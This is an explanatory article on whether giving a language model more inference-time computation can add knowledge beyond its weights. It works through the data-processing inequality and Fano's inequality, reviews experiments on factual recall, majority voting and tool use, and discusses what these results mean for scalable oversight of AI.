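# Can thinking longer give a model knowledge it lacks, and what follows for overseeing AI

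## What it means to think longer, to lack knowledge, and to oversee a model

A language model is a computer program that answers questions by continuing text. Since about 2024, developers have got much better answers from such models by letting them compute for longer on each question, without changing the model itself. This extra computation is called inference-time compute, or test-time compute. It helps with mathematics and programming, but it is harder to say whether it can ever give a model knowledge that the model lacked at the start. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, seems to rule this out, because processing data cannot add information about the data's source. The answer matters for AI safety because several proposals for supervising strong AI systems use extra computation to make up for the supervisor's limits.

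### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and large models have billions of weights. To produce text, the network takes in all the tokens so far, passes numbers through its layers once, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. A 500-word answer takes several hundred passes, all with the same weights.

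Developers set the weights in training. In the first stage, pre-training, the network predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Later stages adjust them further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that an automatic check accepts. The model's parametric knowledge is what it has stored in its weights by the end of training. It stores a date or a rule of grammar only as a tendency for some tokens to follow others, not as an entry in a list that someone could consult. The weights stay fixed after training, so the questions people ask the model don't change them.

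### Three ways to spend more computation

The network has a fixed number of layers, so one pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. A model can take more steps by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, which becomes input to later passes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube. A model that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejected the pencil and the candle because using them doesn't involve drowning, and settled on the coffee bean.

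Thinking longer brings diminishing returns. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the announcement of an early reasoning model, reports that accuracy on mathematics questions grows with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling adds roughly the same improvement.

Some of the benefit does not depend on the content of the chain of thought. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. With this filler, the model answered 26.2% of 1,000 hard factual questions correctly on the first try, against 20.6% with no chain. A single "Let me think." helped less than the long string, so the additional passes through the network helped by themselves. But real chains did better than filler, and on these questions filler beyond about 2,000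 tokens made the answers worse.

Another way to use computation is to put the same question to the model many times and keep the best answer. The answers differ because a program draws each token at random. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give the example of five runs at a task that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One run picked at random scores 5.4 on average, the better of two randomly picked runs averages 7.1, and the best of all five scores 9. The whole gain comes from picking among the runs, since no single run has improved. Picking requires a way to tell a good answer from a bad one, such as a majority vote or a checker, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate answer.

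*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that results can depend substantially on how the final answer is chosen from several attempts. Five inexpensive models each wrote up to three programs for each of 100 problems. When each model chose among its own programs, 376 of the 500 final submissions were correct. Choosing whichever program passed the most example tests printed with the problem raised this to 453. Using the first available program whenever a model failed to return a usable choice recovers 61 of the 77 lost submissions, so bad judgement explains only a little of the gap. Researchers often avoid the issue of selection by reporting pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. This measure assumes that a correct attempt will always be chosen if there is one.

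Finally, a model can work with copies of itself, exchanging text as they go, and can use tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Wang and colleagues compared all three ways on a machine-learning task with a top score of 100, using agents, which are models set up to act over many steps. Each method got 12 agent-hours in total. A single agent averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and only 52.7 after 12. The better of two separate 6-hour attempts scored higher than the 12-hour agent, and two agents that shared notes for 6 hours scored higher than both. All of these agents could also call the task's scorer as they worked, so they got some outside information as well as thinking.

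OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the same mixture on a far larger scale. About 10,000 agents working at once settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. They could run code and read a stored snapshot of the internet, and OpenAI moved them to a further-trained version of the model partway through, so the weights changed too. The difference between tools and copies matters for the question of new knowledge, because a search engine can return a fact that no copy holds, whereas a copy has the same weights as the original.

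### Four things a model can lack

A model may lack a fact because its training data never contained it. If no document in the data gives a certain private person's birthday, the model can't work it out from other people's birthdays. Models tend to guess in such cases. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. More attempts would eventually produce the right date, and a list of all 366 dates would certainly include it, but if a date was never in the data, nothing in the model identifies it as the right one.

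A model can also store a fact in its weights and fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a model may be able to say that the rock band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band first played there. To distinguish this from ignorance, they give the model the opening of the Wikipedia passage that contains the fact. If the model correctly supplies the missing piece in more than half of its tries, they count the fact as stored. They count it as known only if the model can answer four questions about it, two in each direction. By this test GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts, yet without a chain of thought they could not recall 25 to 33%. The facts all came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text, so we can infer little from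 these figures about more obscure facts, such as private birthdays.

Then there are consequences that nobody has worked out yet. For example, a model may have no stored answer to whether 8,633 is prime because the question never came up in training. But it has the definition of a prime and the rules of division, which are enough to settle the question without any new fact about the world. If 8,633 is not prime, it has a prime divisor no larger than its square root, which is just under 93, so there are only 24 primes to try. The first 23 leave a remainder, but the last, 89, goes in exactly 97 times, so 8,633 is not prime.

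Playing chess well is a skill, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. A model may have stored the rules and a great many games and still lose to a club player, because it cannot pick good moves in positions that nobody has written about. In principle, the rules determine the best move in every position, much as arithmetic determines whether 8,633 is prime, but working it out in full would take far more computation than anyone has. Strong players instead judge which positions are good and look some moves ahead. For a program, looking ahead takes computation during the game, while judging positions better requires better weights, and therefore training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, combined the two. Search made the current version play better than it could unaided, and training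 then brought the next version's unaided play closer to what the search had found.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, name the distinction between these cases. A question is information-limited if the information the model holds cannot settle it, however long the model computes. It is compute-limited if that information determines the answer but the model has not yet extracted it or worked it out. The private birthday is information-limited, while the Boardwalk question and the prime are compute-limited. Chess is also compute-limited in principle, though the computation may be out of reach.

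### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory puts numbers on uncertainty. The entropy of an unknown quantity X, written H(X), measures in bits how unsure one should be about it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities has n bits. A birthday that could fall on any of 365 dates with equal chance has log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Where some possibilities are likelier than others the entropy is lower, and the general formula is

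H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

with the sum running over every possible value x and its probability p(x).

Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a friend who saw it reports the result correctly nine times in ten. Before the report the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards one side has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves

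−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The report therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. It would carry none if the friend were right only half the time. If the friend were always wrong, it would carry a full bit, because a listener who knew this could reverse the report. Rereading the report ten times adds no information about the coin. A report from a second friend, equally reliable and with independent errors, raises the total to about 0.74 bits.

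To apply this to a language model, let X be the correct answer to a question and Y the model's weights. If nothing in training bore on a person's birthday, the mutual information between that birthday and the weights is zero, which describes the model's ignorance well. Mutual information can't describe uncertainty about whether 8,633 is prime, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computation. For such a reader the question has no entropy, since the number itself determines the answer. A person with a pencil is unsure at first and becomes sure by dividing, without being told anything.

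### The oversight problem

People who train or use a model have to judge its work. The overseer is whoever does the judging, whether a person or a weaker AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common part of training, these judgements also shape the model, because developers adjust its weights to make answers like those people rated highly more likely. If the raters cannot tell whether a convincing answer is correct, they will reward convincing answers even when they are wrong. The oversight problem is how an overseer can reliably judge the work of a model stronger than the overseer.

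Some work is easy to check even when it was hard to do. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Nobody had to read them because, according to OpenAI, another 17 hours of machine work translated the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step. No such checker exists for legal advice or a plan for running a hospital.

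Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let an overseer judge work that would be too hard to judge unaided, and the main proposals do this with extra computation. In amplification, the overseer splits a question into parts and copies of a model answer them. In debate, two models argue against each other and the overseer judges. Other methods supply an AI critic that looks for faults in the work. If extra computation can only rearrange the information the overseer already has, these methods cannot help with a question whose answer lies outside that information. If it can also bring out stored facts and work out consequences, they may close part of the gap between overseer and model, and it becomes important to know which part.

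## The data-processing inequality and the argument against thinking longer

The case against thinking longer rests on a theorem about three quantities. X is something a person wants to know, Y is the evidence that person has about it, and Z is anything they compute from the evidence. Mathematicians write X → Y → Z and call this a Markov chain when Z depends on X only through Y, so that Z holds no further clue to X for anyone who already has Y. The data-processing inequality applies to every such chain:

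I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Suppose the friend who reports a hidden coin toss correctly nine times in ten sends the report through a messenger, who mistakenly reverses it one time in ten. The message arrives correct 82% of the time, since neither person errs in 81% of cases and their errors cancel in another 1%. It carries about 0.32 bits of information about the coin, down from 0.53 in the friend's report. A perfect messenger would deliver all 0.53 bits, and no messenger who hadn't seen the coin could deliver more.

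Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, proves the inequality in a few lines. The proof uses conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), which is the number of bits that Y adds about X for someone who already has Z. This is never negative, since extra evidence cannot make a person more uncertain on average. The proof also uses the chain rule, by which Y and Z together give the same total information about X whichever of them comes first:

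I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

Because Z depends on X only through Y, it adds nothing for someone who already has Y, so the second term on the left is zero. That leaves

I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z),

and since the subtracted term cannot be negative, I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). The subtracted term is also the exact amount lost in processing, which for the careless messenger is about 0.21 bits. Chodrow adds that processing can still be worth doing, because it can make a computation tractable or reduce the effect of noise. It just can't "create information out of thin air".

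### Applying the theorem to a language model

Zhao and colleagues turned this into an argument about language models. Let A be the correct answer to a prompt c, M the trained model, T the transcript of its reasoning, and R its final response. They define thinking longer broadly, as any procedure that sends a series of queries to a fixed model and then computes a response from the transcript. Each query may depend on the prompt and on everything the model has produced so far. The definition covers a long chain of thought, many separate attempts followed by a vote, and procedures that read the probabilities the model assigns to candidate answers. It excludes procedures that use a search engine or any other outside source, or that change the weights.

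It can seem odd to treat M as an uncertain quantity, since the developers have a file with every weight in it. But mutual information is about how one thing would have varied with another. Had a person been born on a different day, the documents about that person might have been different, and so might the weights that came out of training. The answer can therefore influence the weights, the weights influence the transcript, and the transcript determines the response:

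A → M → T → R.

Applying the inequality to each link gives the theorem:

I(A;R|c) ≤ I(A;T|c) ≤ I(A;M|c).

The "|c" means that each quantity counts only information beyond what the prompt itself supplies.

Zhao and colleagues show that this is a Markov chain by going through the transcript one round at a time. In each round, the procedure chooses a query by a rule that uses only the history so far, and the model produces a reply that depends only on its weights and the query. Neither step uses the true answer A, so for given weights, the probability of each possible transcript does not depend on A.

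This proof already allows for randomness, because the draws that pick each token and any other random numbers the procedure uses are independent of A. If a model with no information about a birthday produces ten dates, different draws would have produced ten other dates that were just as likely to include the right one. Repeated sampling can still reveal more of what the weights already contain, because it shows which answers the weights make most likely.

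### What the weights contain and what the model can say at once

The theorem gives a model's immediate answer and its considered answer the same ceiling, I(A;M|c), and does not rank them against each other. It would imply that the considered answer can be no better, as people sometimes claim, only if the model computed that answer from the immediate one alone, so that the chain ran from A to the immediate answer to the considered one. But the network runs again for every token, using all of its weights each time.

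The difference can be large. Suppose a model has stored people's birthdays but recalls them poorly, giving the right date 30% of the time and spreading its other answers evenly over the remaining 364 dates. A single answer carries about 1.7 bits about the birthday. In twenty attempts, the right date appears about six times and a wrong date hardly ever appears more than twice, so the most frequent date is nearly always right. Together, the twenty attempts carry close to the full 8.5 bits needed to specify a birthday. This is consistent with the theorem, because the weights contained all 8.5 bits from the start.

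A network's structure may also prevent a model from saying at once what its weights determine. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) treats a single pass through the network as a circuit that a longer input makes wider but never deeper. The paper shows that if a chain of thought raises accuracy above what such a circuit can reach, no shallow computation could have written that chain, so its tokens must build on one another over many steps. A single pass is enough to read the answer from the completed chain.

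### Arbitrary facts and the limit on accuracy

The theorem limits accuracy when the weights contain little or no information about the answer. Zhao and colleagues describe such cases using a model of "arbitrary facts" from Kalai and colleagues. Each prompt has m candidate answers, each equally likely to be correct, and the answers to different prompts are independent. Birthdays come close to fitting this model, with 364 wrong dates for each right one. If the training data contained nothing about a particular fact, independence makes I(A;M|c) exactly zero.

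Real facts are often rare in the training data rather than absent from it, and models can give false answers about rare facts too. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should be expected to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

To turn missing information into a rate of error, Zhao and colleagues use Fano's inequality, one of the oldest results in information theory. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by imagining someone who has the response R and wants to find out A. This person first asks whether R is correct. If P is the probability of error, the uncertainty about that yes-or-no question is h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1−P) log₂ (1−P), which is never more than 1 bit. If R is wrong, at most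 m − 1 candidates remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂ (m−1) further bits. Since this happens only a fraction P of the time,

H(A|R) ≤ h(P) + P log₂ (m−1).

Two simplifications make this easier to use: replacing h(P) with its maximum of 1 bit, and replacing m − 1 with m. All m answers are equally likely, so H(A|R) equals log₂ m minus the information that R carries about A. By the theorem, that information is at most I(A;M|c). Putting these together gives

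P ≥ 1 − (I(A;M|c) + 1) / log₂ m.

For a birthday that never appeared in training, I(A;M|c) is zero and log₂ 365 is about 8.51, so the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/8.51, or about 88%, however long the model thinks. Guessing blindly among 365 dates is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time, so the bound is correct but loose. Nearly all of the slack comes from the first simplification. At an error rate of 99.7%, the response is almost certainly wrong, so h(P) is only about 0.03 bits, but the simplification replaces it with a whole bit. Without the simplifications, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of exactly 364/365.

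The slack matters less as the number of candidates grows. With a million equally likely answers, the simplified bound is about 95%. For a yes-or-no question it is zero, which makes it useless, while the full version correctly gives 50%.

The actual error rate can be much higher than even a tight lower bound. If a model has learned only that someone was born in autumn, it has 2 bits of information about the birthday, because autumn covers about 91 days, or a quarter of the year. The simplified formula allows an error rate as low as 65%, but the model will be wrong 99% of the time if it guesses one of those 91 days.

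The analysis so far has counted "I don't know" as an error, though for most purposes it is much better than a false date. Zhao and colleagues derive a separate limit for false answers. The share of questions that a model answers falsely is at least the share it attempts minus the highest accuracy the bound allows. For absent birthdays that accuracy is about 12%, so a model that attempts 90% of the questions must answer at least 78% of all the questions falsely. If longer thinking makes a model more willing to answer without giving it access to more information, false answers will increase. The theorem gives no reason to expect that change, but Zhao and colleagues observed it in several of the models they tested.

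### A student's hidden misconception

The unknown fact may also be about the user. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a student who is asked for (−2)² and writes −4. The student may have ignored the brackets and computed −(2²), multiplied −2 by the exponent, or made a careless slip despite understanding the rule.

Suppose a model writes a long chain of thought about the student, using only the problem, the written answer and random draws that are independent of the student. Xu and Yu prove that this chain carries no further information about which misconception the student has, because, given the problem and the answer, the probability of any chain is the same whichever mistake the student made. The weights may hold useful knowledge about how common each mistake is among students in general. But if the two misconceptions have a probability of 40% each and a slip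 has 20%, every method of diagnosis based on the problem and answer will be wrong at least 60% of the time. The result is mathematical, and Xu and Yu report no trials with students.

A student's reply to a new question can give the model information about the student that its chain of thought can't, though the model can work out which question to ask by thinking. For (−3)², the correct rule gives 9, ignoring the brackets gives −9, and multiplying by the exponent gives −6, so the reply would help show which rule the student used. (−2)³ would be a poor choice because the correct rule and the bracket mistake both give −8.

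### Three assumptions behind the argument

The argument assumes that no information enters from outside, so every clue about A must pass through the weights. If the model can also consult an outside source O, Zhao and colleagues show that the ceiling becomes I(A;M,O|c), the information in the weights and the source together, which may be much higher. Outside information can be harder to spot than a search result. In a blog post defending the inequality, Nottingham points out that it can enter through the choice of processing function. One proposed counterexample takes some data and subtracts the true average of the distribution they came from, which makes the data more useful. But only someone who already knew the true average could have written that function. Pass@k also brings in outside information, because whoever scores the attempts needs an answer key. Under that scoring, a list of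 every date in the year would get a perfect score on birthdays.

The argument also requires the answer to be uncertain given the prompt. Otherwise the theorem is still true, but it doesn't limit how often a model can get the answer right. For example, when the question is whether 8,633 is prime, H(A|c) is zero and the theorem reads 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) uses the same inequality to define a ceiling on reliability, which is the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code, and below 1 for factual questions, where the prompt leaves out relevant information. But Majumdar counts only information in the prompt, so the ceiling doesn't include facts stored in the weights.

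The argument weakens in the same way when some answers are much more likely than others. Asked which language people mainly speak in a small Brazilian town, a model with no information about that town can say "Portuguese" and will almost always be right. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues give a version of the bound that replaces log₂ m with H(A|c), which falls as the answer becomes easier to guess.

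Information-limited and compute-limited questions differ in how much uncertainty about A would remain for a reader who had the prompt and the weights and could compute without limit. That quantity is H(A|c) − I(A;M|c). The second term alone can't distinguish the two kinds of question, because I(A;M|c) is zero both for the absent birthday and for the question about 8,633.

| Question | Uncertainty given the prompt | Information in the weights | Uncertainty left over | Kind of question |
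|---|---|---|---|---|
| A birthday absent from the training data | 8.5 bits | 0 | 8.5 bits | Information-limited |
| A birthday the model has stored but recalls 30% of the time | 8.5 bits | 8.5 bits | 0 | Compute-limited |
| Whether 8,633 is prime | 0 | 0 | 0 | Compute-limited |

Many questions combine the two. Zhao and colleagues write the answer as A = f(c,K), where K is background knowledge and f is the reasoning that applies it. To name the day of the week someone was born, a model needs to know the date, which is background knowledge, and do some calendar arithmetic, which is reasoning. If the date is in the weights, more thinking can help the model recall it and do the arithmetic. If it isn't, the model has only about a one-in-seven chance of naming the right day, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

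The remaining assumption is that the reader has unlimited computation, since mutual information counts everything such a reader could extract. For example, this reader could try every possible key to an encrypted letter until one produced sensible text, so a long enough encrypted letter carries as much information for them as the original, even though it looks like gibberish to everyone else. Likewise, I(A;M|c) includes whatever the weights imply about A, even if no practical procedure could ever extract it.

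In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) accept the inequality and use it to critique models that train on their own outputs. But they too point out that, with finite resources, different ways of representing and searching the same information make different parts of it accessible. In their words, the conservation of information "sets a ceiling; it does not choose an empirical method". A real model may be so far below that ceiling that it could keep improving with more computation for as long as anyone is willing to pay for it.

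## Facts about the world: recalling them and looking them up

Simple factual questions show how far a model falls short of its ceiling, because they require little reasoning. If someone asks who won a certain prize in 2010, the weights either contain the name or don't, and thinking can help only with recalling it. Researchers test this with closed-book questions, which a model must answer without search or other sources. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments more thinking adds almost nothing, while in others it recovers about half of the stored facts that a model had failed to recall.

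### Making the chain of thought longer

Zhao and colleagues put closed-book questions to 14 reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. They took 800 questions from SimpleQA, which mostly asks for single obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Another 600 came from FACTS Parametric, whose questions resemble what people type into a search engine ("highest hockey stadium in india"). The 824 questions from FRAMES often combine several facts. For example, a model has to recall both the year Picasso died and Pink Floyd's albums to name the one that came out that year.

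The researchers lengthened the thinking by whatever method each model allowed. Five OpenAI models and xAI's Grok-3 mini have an effort setting (such as low, medium or high). Google's two Gemini 2.5 models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of thinking tokens, which ranged from 256 to 2,048 for Gemini and from 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude. For the five remaining models, all open, the researchers inserted the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions when given that instruction, so the researchers dropped it for those two.

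More thinking hardly changed most models' accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low effort, and its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 percentage points from nearly three times as much thinking. GPT-5 and the open model gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then nothing at high effort, although their thinking more than doubled again. The Gemini models gained more, over 6 points on SimpleQA, when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. At the smaller budget, they had often run out of tokens before finishing their reasoning. Raising the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further improvement.

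False answers often became more common with longer thinking. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered falsely rose by more than 15 percentage points as its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rise was 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. These errors rarely replaced correct answers. On SimpleQA, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Two models, Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, gave fewer false answers after longer thinking, but mainly because they declined more questions. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer on SimpleQA, it switched to "I don't know" 93% of the time and to the correct answer 7%. Longer thinking changed how often these models attempted an answer much more than how often they were right.

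The chains of thought from gpt-oss-20b suggest how a model can grow more confident in an answer without new evidence. In one chain about an award, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", with only invented details in between. Zhao and colleagues also report that on SimpleQA the wrong answer first appears 17% of the way through the chain at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. High-effort chains are over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably still appears after more tokens than at low effort. But the model also writes far more text after the wrong answer appears, and much of that text repeats it.

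Asking a model many times and taking a majority vote also did little to improve accuracy. With 15 attempts instead of one, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4 points on SimpleQA, while the other four models gained about 1 point or showed no steady improvement. Voting works very well when a model's wrong answers are scattered, as in the earlier example of a half-remembered birthday. The small gains suggest that on real questions the model often lacks the information or keeps giving the same wrong answer. Voting did reduce false answers in all five models, by around 5 points for o3-mini and more than 15 for the DeepSeek model, mostly because "I don't know" won the vote more often.

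### Thinking compared with not thinking

All of these experiments compare some thinking with more thinking. Zhao and colleagues also compared a little thinking with none, or almost none, in six models. The table gives their SimpleQA results as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking | False without thinking | False with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
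| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 |

GPT-5's accuracy doubled with an average of fewer than 500 thinking tokens. Part of the gain came from attempting more questions, but the share of its attempts that were correct also rose, from 45% to 74%. The two Qwen models, which are much smaller, gained nothing, as one would expect if they had never stored most of these facts. On FRAMES, which also requires combining facts, all six models improved, and GPT-5 rose from 14.6% to 64.9%.

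Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found the same pattern on easier questions from a trivia collection and from real Google searches. When they forced three models to leave the chain of thought empty, accuracy fell by 6.9 points on average. They also trained gpt-oss-20b by rewarding correct answers to trivia questions. Its score on trivia questions outside the training set rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, so recall is partly a skill that a model can learn. But better recall can't help much when a model has stored few of the facts being tested. On SimpleQA, the same training raised the score only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

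### Which facts thinking recovers

To test whether thinking brings back stored facts, researchers need to know which facts a model has stored. Calderon and colleagues test for storage by giving a model the opening of the relevant Wikipedia passage. They compared 13 models with and without thinking, collecting eight responses to every question, about 4.5 million in all. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly, and no more than about 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. The successes in the second group may come from guesses, inference, or stored facts that the test missed.

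The leading models could recall 10 to 20% of all the facts only by thinking. Even with thinking, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11 to 12% of the facts, although they had stored nearly all of them.

Thinking narrows the gap in recall between rare and popular facts, but rare facts that the model can't recall directly are still harder to recover. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. Because the model had missed many more of the rare facts without thinking, the larger gain corrected about 55% of those failures, compared with about 73% for popular facts.

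Models also have trouble recalling a fact when the question reverses the order in which the source text gave it, for example by naming the Boardwalk club and asking for the band. Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and by 12 on direct ones. When picking the right answer from a list, most models did at least as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, even without thinking. So the link between band and club is in the weights, and the models have trouble producing the name without seeing it listed.

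### Two ways thinking helps recall

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether thinking helps a model recall single facts, though it is not obvious why it would. They used three models whose thinking can be switched on and off, and drew 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions in both modes. They compared the modes on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If thinking only made already likely answers more likely, its advantage should shrink as k grows, because the model without thinking would eventually produce the same answers. Instead, the advantage persisted and often widened.

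Calderon and colleagues found that when models trained to think did so, a higher proportion of their repeated answers to the same question were correct. This is evidence against the explanation that thinking helps only by producing more varied guesses, since greater variety wouldn't raise that proportion. Pass@k alone can't rule out that explanation because it counts a question as solved if any of the guesses is correct.

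Thinking helps partly by giving the network more passes before it must answer. Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer, and it is why replacing the chain of thought with a repeated "Let me think." still improves accuracy. When asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame admitted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without thinking. With thinking it gave the right year, 2018, though its chain of thought only restated the question and outlined a search it could not carry out. A long stretch of filler also led to 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not.

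The content of the chain of thought matters too, because recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming. To test it, they extracted the facts from each chain and removed any that merely restated the question or linked it to the correct answer or the model's own final answer. They then gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length.

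The question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" shows the effect. Without thinking, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla", but with thinking it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. When the researchers switched thinking off and supplied the list without the tenth king, the model still answered Birendra. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

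Because the model supplies these facts itself, some of them may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked each one by running the same model again with web search. On a corrected version of SimpleQA, 41.4% of chains containing only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of chains containing at least one false fact. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference. A gap remained when the researchers compared chains written for the same question, but this doesn't prove the false facts caused the errors.

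Keeping only the chains whose facts were all true would raise accuracy on this set from 27.9% to 31.3%. The checker looked the facts up, so part of that gain depends on outside information. Preferring chains that mention any facts, without checking them, would give 30.2%.

### Where the gains stop

The two groups of experiments are compatible because they test different increases in thinking. Calderon and Gekhman compared no thinking with a model's normal thinking, while most of Zhao's comparisons start from a model that is already thinking. GPT-5's results on SimpleQA show the effect of both increases. One common SimpleQA score averages a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the questions it attempts. By that score, the figures in the table put GPT-5 at about 28% without thinking and 53% with a little. Zhao and colleagues report that it stays around 52% even with ten times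 as many thinking tokens.

The questions also differ. Calderon's facts come from Wikipedia, and the leading models have stored nearly all of them, so there is a lot that thinking can help them recall. SimpleQA's questions are meant to expose gaps in a model's knowledge, and a small model may have stored very few of the answers.

The gains may stop early because a few hundred tokens are enough for the model to recall the related facts that lead to an answer. Once it has recalled the answer, thinking longer doesn't help. If the answer isn't in the weights, a longer chain gives the model more room to invent support for a guess. Meaningless filler also stopped helping beyond a certain length.

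Newer models' accuracy also levels off near their highest effort settings. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing company, runs a knowledge test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In one set of its results from 2026, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 56% at high effort and 57% at the next setting up. Later that year, the company measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66% and 67% on its two highest settings. These comparisons don't cover lower effort, but at the top settings, moving to a better model improved accuracy far more than raising the effort did.

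### Tools that observe and tools that only compute

If a fact is missing from the weights, the model has to get it from outside, usually through a tool. Zhao and colleagues' theorem allows for this by adding the outside source's information to the ceiling. But not every tool is an outside source in this sense, even if it is a separate program.

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), a survey of how language models use tools, divides the tools' functions into perception, action and computation. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available tools in a similar way. Some read data, for instance by searching the web or a ticket seller's listings. Some analyse data, and the rest change something, for instance by editing a file or sending money. Judging by downloads, tools that change something grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

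A tool can supply a missing fact only if its response to the same request could change if the fact were different. A web search for someone's birthday might return a different date if they had been born on another day. A thermometer would give a different reading on a colder day, and a person asked about their own plans would reply differently if the plans had changed. These tools observe the world. A calculator only computes, so it returns 97 for 8,633 divided by 89 whatever else is true of the world. It can settle a compute-limited question faster and more reliably than a chain of thought, but no number of calculations will reveal a birthday that the model never stored.

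Programs that the model writes and runs are usually like the calculator, because their output follows from the code and its input. The same is true of proof assistants, which check whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. The model may not have foreseen the result and may learn a lot from it, but the result still follows from what the model supplied.

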